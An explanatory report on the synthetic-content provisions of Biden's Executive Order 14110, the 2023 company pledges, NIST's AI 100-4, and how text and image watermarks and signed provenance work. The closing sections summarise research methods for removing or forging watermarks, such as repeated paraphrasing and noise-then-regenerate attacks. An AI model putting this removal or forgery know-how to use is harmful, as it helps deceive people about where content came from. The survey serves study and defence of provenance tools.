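# Labelling, watermarking and authenticating AI-generated content under Biden's Executive Order 14110

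## What the order directed, what companies pledged and what was delivered

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a directive on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The order covered matters ranging from safety tests for large models to visas for engineers. One short part, section 4.5, dealt with synthetic content, which the order defined as information, such as images, video, audio and text, "significantly modified or generated by algorithms, including by AI". The order's official text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), sets out the aim of providing labels and records of origin that would let Americans tell whether content was made by AI. Several large AI companies had voluntarily made the White House a similar promise in July 2023.

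### One picture, from generator to viewer

Four different things go by the name of "marking" AI content, and it helps to follow a single picture through all of them.

An online image generator can add a watermark to a picture by changing many pixel values in a pattern that is too faint for the eye to notice but that the service's own software can recognise later. The watermark is part of the image, so it travels wherever the picture goes. The service can also attach signed metadata, a short record of which model made the file and when, with a digital signature that reveals later tampering. The best-known format for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group with an open specification, and is presented to users as Content Credentials.

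The person then posts the picture on a social network. The network's software may drop the attached metadata while processing the upload, but a robust watermark should survive, because resizing or compression changes the pixels without erasing the pattern. In *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, therefore suggests using both, because the watermark lasts and the metadata can carry more detail to those who still receive it.

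Next the network runs a detector, software that looks for the watermark and returns a score or a verdict. The detector can always make mistakes, either reporting a watermark that is not there or missing one that is. Other detectors look instead for traces that AI generation tends to leave.

Viewers see only the result of the last step. If the network acts on the verdict, it puts a label such as "Made with AI" under the picture. A missing label could mean that the picture came from a camera, the generator never marked it, someone removed the mark, or the network did not check.

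A visible logo across an image is both a watermark and a label, which is one reason people confuse the terms. A camera maker, newspaper or government agency can also use the same techniques to sign its genuine pictures, so that viewers can confirm where they came from. NIST reserves the term "content authentication" for this use. Section 4.5 of the order covered both identifying AI-generated content and authenticating genuine content.

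### The companies' pledges

In July 2023 seven AI companies signed eight voluntary commitments, which the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The signatories included Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Apple Joins White House AI Security Commitment* (2024). In the fifth commitment, the companies agreed to develop ways for users to tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated, "including robust provenance, watermarking, or both".

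The words "or both" let each company choose its method. A company can keep the promise by attaching signed metadata without altering the pixels, or by watermarking the pixels without attaching metadata. The companies also undertook to provide tools or APIs (interfaces that other software can query) to determine whether a particular item came from their own system. A journalist with a picture of unknown origin would therefore have to check with each company in turn. The mark must identify the service or model that produced the content, but it need not carry any information about the user who requested it. The commitment does not require a label that viewers would see without looking for it.

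The companies' pledge does not cover text, although text is most of what a chatbot produces and the order's definition of synthetic content includes it. The pledge also excludes audio and images that people can readily tell from reality, and output designed to be recognisable as a company's own, such as the default voice of an AI assistant. It applies to systems introduced "after the watermarking system is developed", but sets no deadline for developing one.

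The largest gap is in the scope of the commitments. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time (the examples given are GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2). On a literal reading, companies did not have to mark the output of any image generator already on the market in July 2023, or of any later one that fell short of the best. A test of overall power makes some sense for biological or cyber risks, but it is an odd test for marking content, because a model well behind the frontier may be quite capable of making a picture convincing enough for a forger.

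On 12 September 2023 the administration announced a second round of commitments from eight companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They signed a slightly different document, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, with the same fifth commitment and a new scope clause. The new clause covered models more advanced than the signing company's own best model, so a company's next, better model would be in scope even if it did not overtake the market leader, as the July wording had required. Both versions excluded existing products. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

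Neither text includes a penalty for non-compliance or a way to check compliance. The July document describes the pledges as a first step towards binding obligations and says the companies intend them to last until regulations cover substantially the same issues. Evidence on adoption is needed to judge whether the signatories kept their pledges.

### What section 4.5 ordered

The October order gave all its instructions on marking AI-generated content to federal officials and did not require any private company to watermark, sign or label anything. It did require some companies to report to the government. Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training runs and safety tests, but they did not have to report on marking.

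Section 4.5 set up a chain of four steps. The Secretary of Commerce had 240 days to send a report to the president's national security adviser and to the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, which also sets management rules for federal agencies. The report had to identify existing and possible future standards, tools and practices for six purposes:

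- authenticating content and tracking its provenance;
- labelling synthetic content, for instance with watermarks;
- detecting synthetic content;
- preventing generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of real people without their consent;
- testing the software used for all of this;
- auditing and maintaining synthetic content.

Within 180 days of submitting that report, Commerce was to work with OMB on guidance about the existing tools for authentication and detection, covering the same six purposes. The order does not specify whom this guidance was for. OMB then had a further 180 days to issue guidance to federal agencies on labelling and authenticating the digital content that they produce or publish. This was meant to strengthen public confidence in official material, so it would have covered genuine content, such as a video of a press conference, as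 well as AI-made content, such as an illustration in a leaflet.

The fourth step fell to the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which maintains the government's purchasing rules. The order required the council only to "consider amending" those rules in light of the guidance, and set no deadline. This was the only part of section 4.5 that might have affected private firms, since a purchasing rule requiring marked output would have applied to any vendor seeking federal business.

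Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) kept a public tracker of the order's tasks and calculated the latest date each deadline allowed: 26 June 2024 for the report, 23 December 2024 for the Commerce guidance and 21 June 2025 for the OMB guidance. Each deadline after the first was counted from the completion of the previous document, so finishing one early would have brought the later dates forward. The full sequence could take 600 days, but Biden had 448 days left in his term when he signed the order. The OMB guidance, the step with the most practical effect on government content, therefore depended either on officials working well ahead of schedule or on the result of the 2024 election.

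Section 10.1(b) separately required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI within 150 days, by 28 March 2024, including recommendations on "reasonable steps to watermark or otherwise label output from generative AI". The labelling provision covered only agencies' own AI output, and AI in national security systems was exempt. The guidance was due three months before Commerce had to report on which marking techniques existed.

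### What NIST delivered

NIST did the work for Commerce. It asked the public for information in December 2023 and published a draft of *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (AI 100-4) on 29 April 2024. Its questions to readers included whether the draft covered the whole technical landscape, what the current state of watermarking was, and what else might prevent sexual abuse imagery. NIST listed 48 submissions received by the 2 June deadline. They came from Adobe, C2PA, the provenance company Truepic, the child-protection group Thorn, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the recording industry, Lockheed Martin and a few individuals, among others.

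NIST published the final version on 20 November 2024. It surveys techniques and imposes no requirements. After a short account of harms, the longest chapter covers recording provenance through watermarks and metadata, detecting synthetic content, and, briefly, how people perceive the resulting notices. Another chapter covers testing, and the last substantive chapter fits the techniques into NIST's existing framework for managing AI risks. Appendices list current standards and tools. NIST also narrowed the order's definition in practice. Because "significantly modified by algorithms" could include a heavily retouched holiday photograph, the agency concentrated on content that AI generates or changes in a way that affects how people interpret it.

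Sexual abuse imagery has its own chapter because labelling does little to prevent the harm. NIST had explained in the April draft that disinformation does its damage by spreading, while an abusive image of a real person harms that person as soon as it exists. Labelling the image as AI-generated therefore comes too late. The chapter describes how developers and platforms can intervene. Developers can filter training data so that models never learn from such material, block requests for it, and screen the images that models produce. Once investigators have confirmed that an image is abusive, they can store a hash, a short numerical fingerprint that platforms use to recognise further copies. The chapter also covers provenance records and adversarial testing of models.

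NIST concludes that "none of these techniques offer comprehensive solutions on their own", and that the value of each depends on what it is used for and how well people implement it. For elections, defence or criminal investigations, it recommends layering several techniques. It also warns that transparency can mislead, because people may trust a real photograph with valid credentials and a false caption more than they should. NIST became more cautious over seven months of comment and revision. The final summary, unlike the April one, says that researchers have not fully examined how well many of the techniques work, and that most may be years away from wide use on mobile devices.

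The U.S. Department of Commerce released the final text at the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of nine countries and the European Union. On the same day, governments and foundations at the meeting committed more than $11 million to research on synthetic content. The security and robustness of existing techniques were high on the research agenda, so the sponsors evidently also considered those questions unsettled.

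Covington, a law firm, told clients in *November 2024 Developments Under President Biden's AI Executive Order* (2024) that AI 100-4 fulfils section 4.5(a), which called for a report to the White House. The content matches closely, since NIST's summary repeats the six purposes almost word for word. But the official accounts differ slightly from Covington's. NIST's *Synthetic Content* (2023), a web page last updated on the day of the draft, described AI 100-4 as a document that would "inform" a separate report from the Commerce Secretary. In July 2024 the White House announced that it had received a report on synthetic content from NIST. In October 2024, a month before the final version of AI 100-4 appeared, NIST said in *Carrying Out Executive Order 14110 on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024) that it had written a memo from the Secretary to the White House, and that "a detailed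 report is being finalized".

The memo was most likely the document that met the first deadline, and AI 100-4 is the longer, public version of the same work. The White House gave no exact submission date, but it claimed in July that agencies had met every deadline so far, which would mean the memo was submitted by 26 June.

It is less clear whether AI 100-4 was also the guidance due under section 4.5(b). It was published within the time allowed, it covers the right subjects, and Commerce called it the AI Safety Institute's "first synthetic content guidance report". However, the Commerce announcement does not cite section 4.5(b), and the task list in NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as it stood in January 2025, includes the report but no second document. The word "first" also suggests that the department expected to write more. The safest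 reading is that AI 100-4 served as a report and that Commerce never formally issued anything as the 4.5(b) guidance, though it could have argued that it had.

### After the revocation

Whether the November publication counted as the Commerce guidance made no difference to what followed. OMB's deadline for its own guidance would have been 19 May 2025 if it counted and 21 June at the latest if it did not, but Trump revoked the order months earlier, on his first day in office. The revocation ended the duty to tell agencies how to label and authenticate official content, and the purchasing council lost the guidance it was meant to consider. OMB does not appear to have issued the 4.5(c) guidance before or after the revocation, but the evidence is thin because the Stanford tracker stopped recording the status of tasks in June 2024.

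Trump's replacement order of 23 January 2025, reproduced in part in *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, directed senior advisers to review everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110 and to draw up an AI action plan. AI 100-4 had always been voluntary, so it never had legal force. The company pledges did not depend on Executive Order 14110.

As of February 2026, several of NIST's standards and measurement efforts were continuing under the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the new name for the AI Safety Institute, according to an update to BABL AI's *Commerce Department Unveils Initiatives to Enhance Safety and Patent Clarity in AI* (2024). The update does not single out synthetic content, and BABL AI is a secondary source, so this is weak evidence that work on marking AI-generated content continued.

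The White House released its AI action plan in July 2025. *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Paul Hastings, lists "combating synthetic media in the legal system" among the plan's initiatives, alongside the protection of free speech in frontier AI systems. The synthetic media initiative concerns what courts can trust, whereas Biden's order started with the public and the government's own output.

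## The case that AI content can be marked and recognised

In July 2023, AI companies made eight promises to the White House. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who co-founded Google Brain, wrote that year that most were too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. Outsiders can check the promise to mark AI-generated content by looking for a detectable mark in a company's pictures, so Ng saw it as a measurable test of voluntary regulation.

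The people who build marking systems claim that a company can make its own output recognisable, with an error rate that it measures and sets in advance. They do not claim to identify all AI content. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) describe the watermark that Google DeepMind built for Google's AI-generated pictures. They consider watermarking more reliable than inspecting a picture for signs of AI, which they expect to get harder as generators improve. Even when inspection correctly identifies a picture as AI-generated, it does not show which system made it.

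### A watermark in the choice of words

Text looks like a poor place to hide anything, since readers see every word. But a writer often has several words that would do equally well, and software can hide a pattern in the choices. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed the best-known way of doing so. It remained popular two years later for its simplicity, according to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025). It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the idea is easier to follow with whole words:

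1. Before the model writes each word, the software feeds the previous word into a secret rule, which shuffles the vocabulary.
2. The software puts a fixed share of the shuffled vocabulary, say half, on a "green" list and the rest on a "red" list. The lists change at every step, so a word that is green in one place may be red in the next.
3. The software adds a small bonus to the score of every green word. The model then picks its next word at random in the usual way, but leans towards green.
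4. Later, a detector that has the rule goes through the text, rebuilds the lists and counts the green words. It needs neither the model nor the user's prompt.

With the bonus that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used in their main example, the model picks the green word about 88% of the time when choosing between a green and a red word that are otherwise equally likely. The bonus hardly matters where only one word makes sense, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A red word that had a 99.9% probability before the bonus still appears more than 99% of the time. This protects the quality of the text but leaves predictable passages with almost no mark.

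A person who has never heard of the rule will hit green words only by chance. The detector measures how far the count exceeds chance:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

T is the number of words checked, G is the number of green ones, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, so γT is the number of green words expected by chance. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, so z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds γT. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z = 4, which unmarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000.

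Suppose that γ is 0.5 and a passage of 200 words contains 142 green ones. The expected number by chance is 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so z is 42 divided by 7.1, or about 5.9, which is high enough for the detector to report a watermark with great confidence.

A post of 30 words, 21 of them green, has a z of only about 2.2, even though the model leaned towards green almost exactly as much as before. Roughly one unmarked post in seventy would score that high. A platform that checked a million unmarked posts a day and flagged every post scoring at least that high would wrongly flag about 14,000 of them, against about 30 at the threshold of 4. For the short post, the platform should report that the detector found too little evidence, not that a human wrote it.

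In the third case, someone edits the 200-word passage until only 112 green words are left. The score drops to about 1.7, and the detector misses a text that came from the model. An editor who doesn't know the rule would have to replace about 70 well-spaced words to do this, more than a third of the passage. Each replacement also changes the lists for the next word, but about half of the affected words turn out green again by chance.

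Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the method on about 500 unedited, news-like passages of 200 tokens from a small open model. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, which gives a z-score of about 8.4, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. Most of the passages it missed were predictable text, typically text the model was reciting from memory. The result shows that the mark is easy to find in unedited text.

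### Why longer texts and more samples help

For a given share of green words above chance, z grows with the square root of the text's length. The edited passage above was still 56% green. At that share, a text of about 1,100 words would reach the threshold of 4 despite equally heavy editing.

*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), a follow-up paper by the same research group, tested watermarked text that people and other AI models had paraphrased. Paraphrasing weakened the watermark, but paraphrasers tend to keep some of the original phrases. After strong paraphrasing by humans, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to find the watermark, with a false positive rate of one in 100,000. Many essays and articles are long enough for this, but a product review or a text message is too short.

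Short texts can still provide enough evidence when combined, if they come from one source. If ten 30-word posts each contain 21 green words, no single post justifies a verdict, but together they contain 210 green words out of 300, which gives a combined z of about 6.9.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues proved a more general version of this in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023). Their proof covers any detector, with or without a watermark. It uses the distance between the probability distributions of human and machine text, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If the distance is 0.1, the best possible detector looking at one sample has a hit rate at most ten percentage points above its false positive rate. With 600 independent samples, the gap is at least 95 points. As long as the distance is not zero, enough independent samples will separate the two sources.

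The proof assumes that the samples are independent and all come from the same source, so it would not hold for an account that mixes human and AI posts. It also shows that a good detector exists but does not provide one. A watermark helps because it deliberately widens the distance between human and AI text, and its designer already knows what to look for.

### Text watermarks in real products

Google DeepMind put the idea into practice with its text watermark, SynthID-Text. The model draws a set of candidate words from its normal probabilities, and each candidate gets a secret random score. The candidates then enter a knockout tournament in which the higher-scoring word in each pair advances, and the model writes the winner. A detector later checks whether the words in a passage have unusually high scores. In one version, each word's chance of being chosen, averaged over all possible secret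 scores, is exactly the same as it would be without the watermark.

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes the system and reports a live trial in Google's Gemini chatbot. The trial compared user ratings of nearly 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates differed by no more than a few hundredths of a percentage point, within the range of chance. In Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli named three requirements for such a tool: it must preserve quality and meaning, detect accurately, and run efficiently at very large scale. The Gemini trial is strong evidence that the system meets the first requirement and good evidence that it meets the third. It did not test whether the mark was still detectable after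 users had copied, trimmed and reworded the answers.

Two other large developers followed in 2026, when European Union rules on AI transparency took effect. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* that Anthropic applied its marks worldwide from August. Anthropic's text watermark builds on Google's method, according to a report by The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Kanchwala's *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations* reports that, according to Anthropic, the mark survives copying and light editing, but a detector may miss it in short or fact-heavy passages. In October OpenAI announced its own watermark, textGrain, for ChatGPT users in the EU. These text watermarks go beyond the companies' 2023 pledges to the White House, which did not cover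 text.

OpenAI also published test results, which Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. The detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages with 200 tokens and 95% of those with 400. It did much worse on mathematics, where there are fewer ways to say the same thing. These rates assume that the detector may wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, a far looser standard than three in 100,000.

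The drop to 17% roughly matches the green-list arithmetic. Replacing every fourth word in the 200-word example would disturb half of the checks and cut z from 5.9 to about 3. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI itself calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". So text watermarks work on long passages that people have left mostly unedited, and advocates would be unwise to claim much more.

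### Spreading a signal through a picture

Pictures offer much more room for a watermark. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 of them, each with a brightness between 0 and 255. In a simple scheme, the software generates a secret random pattern of pluses and minuses, one for each pixel. It then makes each plus pixel one level brighter and each minus pixel one level darker, a change nobody will notice.

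The detector takes each pixel's difference from the picture's average brightness, flips the sign wherever the pattern has a minus, and adds up the results. As with green words, only the total is evidence of a mark. In an unmarked picture the terms mostly cancel. In a marked one, every pixel adds one extra unit, 262,144 in total. If brightness typically varies by 50 levels, chance alone would produce a sum of around 25,600, so the marked picture stands out by about ten standard deviations. Cropping away three quarters of the image still leaves about five standard deviations, provided the detector can work out which part remains.

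SynthID's image watermark replaces the fixed pattern with two neural networks, an encoder that adds the mark and a decoder that looks for it. During training, the developers randomly crop, compress, rotate or recolour copies of the marked images before passing them to the decoder. They penalise the decoder for mistakes and limit how visibly the encoder may change the picture. The encoder learns to put the signal where it will survive these alterations and people won't notice it. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use it with any image generator, including another company's.

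The three-way trade-off that NIST describes between capacity, robustness and visible distortion applies here too. A stronger pattern is easier to detect but also easier to see. A longer message spreads the same faint signal over more bits, so each bit is easier to damage. Some pictures are also harder to mark than others. A logo in two flat colours, for example, has no texture to hide a pattern in, and the developer may do better to leave it unmarked.

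Gowal and colleagues tested the version of SynthID they offer to partners on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of everyday change, such as filters, small rotations and text overlays. They set the detector to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images. It found 99.98% of the marks, compared with 90.62% for the best competing system, and 98.06% under the harshest combinations of changes. Human raters also noticed fewer new flaws in pictures marked by SynthID than in those marked by any competing system.

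This is impressive, but DeepMind was testing its own product, and against ordinary changes rather than deliberate attacks. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would also mean a million false alarms in a billion unmarked photographs, so a large platform would need a stricter threshold or a detector that can return an inconclusive result. Gowal and colleagues describe a way to build such a detector.

### What a signature proves

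Signed metadata uses cryptography instead of statistics. Under the C2PA specification, the camera, editing program or AI generator that makes a file also writes a record of what produced the file, when, and what was done to it. The software adds a cryptographic hash of the picture, which changes if even one pixel does, then signs the record with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. A certificate from a recognised authority links the matching public key to the signer's name.

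Anyone's software can then recompute the hash, test the signature with the public key, and check the certificate against a list of trusted authorities. If someone has altered the picture or the record, the check fails. If an editing program that supports the standard crops the picture, it adds and signs a new record that refers to the old one, so the file accumulates a history. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* compares the result to a digital passport and says that it works for both AI and non-AI content.

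A valid signature therefore shows whose key was used to sign the record, though not necessarily who used it, and that the record and picture have not changed since. It does not show that the record is true. Someone could use a camera that signs its images to photograph an AI picture on a good screen. The camera would correctly certify that its sensor captured the scene at a certain time, but viewers could still mistake the AI picture for a real scene. C2PA's members accept this limit. Their specification is meant to establish whether a record is intact and belongs to the file, and people must judge for themselves whether to believe the signer.

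Within that limit, signatures have an advantage over watermarks. A watermark detector always has some false positive rate, but nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature by accident or, as far as anyone knows, forge one deliberately. The signed record can also hold as much detail as the signer likes. However, many platforms discard it.

### Three years of use

DeepMind introduced SynthID on 29 August 2023, five weeks after the White House pledges, according to PPC Land. By May 2025 Google had marked more than 10 billion items, and a year later more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio. *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) puts the October 2026 totals at 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio. The 10 billion figure included individual video frames, at least as Gowal and colleagues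 counted it, so the growth since 2025 is hard to state exactly. Still, a company can almost certainly mark nearly everything its generators produce without customers objecting to the quality.

Competitors have also started to share one system. Gowal and colleagues noted in October 2025 that OpenAI had announced an invisible watermark for its images but not yet released one. In May 2026 OpenAI adopted Google's watermark, SynthID. On 7 October, Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* that the SynthID detector was open to everyone. It recognises media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists Apple as coming soon. A journalist can now check for content from several companies with one query instead of asking each company in turn. OpenAI's own checker looks for both SynthID watermarks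 and C2PA records, though the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, found that it handled only still images and audio.

The shared detector cannot detect other companies' watermarks, and as Constantin reports, a positive result does not tell the user whether AI made the whole file or only edited it. People also run few checks compared with the volume of marked material. Google's totals imply that it marked several hundred million items a day between May and October 2026, while its checks in Search, Gemini and Chrome handled a little over one million requests a day. Gowal and colleagues had expected detectors to run far more often than encoders, because platforms and search engines would check most of what people share. Google's count may leave out such automatic checks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

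The pledge has done better by Ng's test than a sceptic might have predicted in 2023. Several signatories now mark their output in ways that outsiders can check, though OpenAI took almost three years to add an invisible watermark to its images.

### Marks that forgers could remove

Most defenders of marking concede the usual objection that a determined forger can remove a mark or use a generator that never adds one. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible, and that they aimed to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. Defenders argue that marking is still useful for content from people who make no determined effort to evade it.

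Much misleading content starts without any intention to deceive. In March 2023 a man in Chicago used the image generator Midjourney to make a picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket, which he posted online for fun. Other people shared it without that context, and many viewers took it for a photograph. The creator had no reason to remove a watermark, and the people who shared the picture would not have known about one. If the picture had carried a robust watermark, a platform that checked for it could have labelled every repost.

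In some uses of marking, hardly anyone is trying to defeat the mark. AI developers want to keep machine-written text out of their training data because it is often worse than human writing, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues gave this as one reason for watermarking. A developer filtering billions of web pages can tolerate missed detections that a court examining one disputed recording could not.

The argument depends on most people who share AI content leaving its marks alone. This is plausible, because removing a mark takes effort and most people gain nothing from it. The argument is weaker for the cases that worry governments most. Fraudsters and foreign intelligence services have strong reasons to remove marks, and a few of their fakes could do more harm than millions made as jokes. Marking could still help a little by forcing them to use less convenient tools.

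Advocates propose using several techniques at once to make up for the weaknesses of each. NIST recommended pairing watermarks with signed metadata, and OpenAI now does so for images and audio. C2PA's specification also allows a watermark to link to the full signed record, so that software can look it up after a platform has removed the attached copy. The partner version of SynthID can carry 136 bits, or 17 bytes, which is too little for a history of edits but plenty for a reference number.

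A third technique helps against forgery. The company that owns a generator can store a compact fingerprint of each picture the generator produces and compare pictures found later with the stored fingerprints. Gowal and colleagues suggest accepting a picture as the company's own only if it has the right watermark and also matches a stored fingerprint. If an attacker copied the watermark onto a real photograph, the photograph would fail the second check. But the company would have to pay for storage, and false matches become more common as the collection grows, so it might keep each fingerprint only for a limited time.

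## The case that marks can be removed, forged or left out

Several groups of computer scientists argue that watermarks are unreliable when someone has a reason to remove one, forge one or use a generator that doesn't add them.

Sceptics and defenders dispute few of each other's measurements. They disagree about which adversary a mark has to withstand, how much content the detector can analyse, and whether a missed fake or a false accusation does more harm. A watermark good enough to keep machine-written text out of a training set may be useless against an intelligence service and too unreliable to use as evidence against a student.

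### An argument that no watermark is safe

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, distinguish weak watermarks from strong ones. A weak watermark survives a stated set of changes, such as copying or swapping a few words. A strong one survives anything that an attacker with limited computing power can do without badly damaging the quality of the result. They argue that strong watermarks are impossible:

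1. The attacker can judge quality. Given a prompt and two answers, they can tell whether the second is at least as good as the first.
2. The attacker can make small random changes, some of which leave the quality intact, and a long enough chain of these changes can lead from one good answer to practically any other.
3. A watermark with few false positives can mark only a small share of all the good answers.
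4. So an attacker who keeps making changes, and discards any that lower the quality, ends up with an answer that is as good as the original and almost certainly unmarked.

The conclusion applies to every watermark for which the premises hold, including future ones. The attacker doesn't need the secret key or any knowledge of the watermarking method, and can use weaker models than the one that generated the answer.

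An attacker's changes also don't have to keep the meaning. A student who wants an essay on the French Revolution will accept any essay that would earn the same grade. A forger who needs one particular sentence has far fewer acceptable outputs to choose from, and the second premise may fail. Zhang and colleagues reply that watermarking also needs a range of acceptable outputs. If a maths problem has a single correct answer in a fixed format, there is no room to hide a mark in the answer, just as there is no way to alter it without spoiling it.

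The researchers tried the attack on three text watermarks in the output of a small Llama 2 model. For the green-list watermark, the average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, far below the threshold of 4 its inventors used. GPT-4, acting as judge, strongly preferred the original text only slightly more often than it strongly preferred the altered text. However, this comparison includes only successful attacks, so it does not show how often attacks fail.

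*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack often failed. It removed the watermark in 26% of attempts, and in only about 10% once human reviewers had excluded texts whose quality had dropped. Both premises fell short in practice. The best automated judge of quality scored 77% against human ratings, on a measure that combines missed and wrong verdicts. After as many as 1,000 small edits, language models could still tell which of two starting texts an altered text came from. The first model was wrong in 53 of 4,555 tests, and stronger models got those 53 right. The edits evidently move a text away from its starting point much more slowly than the argument requires.

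This is good evidence that the attack was impractical with the tools Harel-Canada and colleagues used. It does not refute the theorem, which applies only if its premises hold. An attacker also only needs to get a text below the detector's threshold, and the text can still be recognisably related to the original at that point. Zhang and colleagues expected the premises to become easier to satisfy as models improved, since a better model is also a better judge of quality. The 10% figure may already be out of date.

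### A narrower proof for pictures

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, remove a watermark by adding random noise to the picture and then using a generative model to rebuild a clean picture from the noisy one. This requires neither a judge of quality nor a chain of changes. Their proof covers only watermarks that keep each marked picture close to an unmarked original, measured pixel by pixel. If the two versions differ by very little, the noise can hide the difference, and no detector can then reliably tell them apart.

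More noise strengthens the guarantee but also destroys more of the picture, so researchers have to test how good the rebuilt version looks. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues removed 98% of the marks made by RivaGAN, a comparatively resilient scheme, and the pictures stayed close to the originals on a standard measure of fidelity.

The proof does not cover watermarks that shape a picture's content from the start of generation, because there is no unmarked original for the picture to stay close to. One such scheme, Tree-Ring, held up better in the researchers' tests. NIST adds that other researchers have since removed Tree-Ring marks, given either enough access to the detector or a large collection of marked images. *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It found that faint marks were provably removable and that stronger ones were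 open to another kind of attack, but it called a robust design "challenging, but not necessarily impossible".

Google's SynthID watermark makes faint changes to finished pictures, so it appears to belong to the class that Zhao and colleagues' proof covers.

### How watermarks in use have fared

NIST cites an early result on text passages of about 225 words. Detection fell to 20% after researchers had another AI model paraphrase the text repeatedly, each time working from the previous paraphrase. The method comes from *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), which found that it only slightly reduced the quality of the text. *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI* (2023) reports that five rounds of paraphrasing cut detection of the green-list watermark from 97% to 15%, with 1% false positives allowed.

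Defenders reply that watermarks survive paraphrasing much better in longer texts, and NIST agrees. But NIST adds that an attacker who has worked out which words a watermark favours can remove it from long texts too. OpenAI's figures for its 2026 watermark suggest that watermarking is still weakest in short or edited text.

Image watermarks survive ordinary changes very well, as Google's own tests of SynthID showed, but deliberate attacks can defeat them. In *MarkNull*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked nine published schemes without access to their keys or detectors. Afterwards the detectors read an average of 53% of the hidden bits correctly, when guessing would give 50%. They also defeated Google's deployed SynthID image watermark every time, with little visible damage.

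That last test used only 20 images. An attack that works 86% of the time would still succeed on all 20 about once in twenty tries, so the true rate could be well below 100%, though it is very unlikely to be low. The attack also took as little as half a second per image. NIST had left open in 2024 whether effort and computing costs would deter malicious users, but at that speed they probably would not deter someone with the right skills and software.

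The defenders' best reply is that few people have those skills or any reason to use them. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) accepts that determined attackers can weaken image watermarks, but notes that the marks survive standard editing. Attacks may also leave traces. Cao and colleagues built a detector for images altered by their own attack and report that it shows promise.

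### Why a false mark can be worse than a missing one

A missing watermark leaves viewers roughly where they would have been without the technology, but a false one gives them a reason to believe something untrue. If a soldier photographed a war crime and someone put an AI company's watermark on the picture, the government responsible could cite the company's own detector as proof that the photograph is fake. *Reject and Report* (2026) connects this danger with the "liar's dividend", the advantage dishonest people gain when everyone knows that convincing fakes exist.

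Forged watermarks could also harm AI companies. NIST gives the example of a forger who makes child sexual abuse images appear to come from a particular generator. It also warns that people may start to ignore watermarks if many turn out to be false.

Watermarks can be forged often enough to matter. NIST reports that forgery reduced the performance of image detectors by about 5 to 20%, depending on the watermark. For some text watermarks, researchers produced text that detectors attributed to somebody else's model 80% of the time. A different AI model wrote that text, so a detector would still have been right to call it synthetic and wrong only about the source.

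Making a text watermark robust makes one kind of forgery easier. A robust watermark is designed to survive small edits, so someone can change a few words to turn a harmless answer into an offensive one that still carries the AI company's mark.

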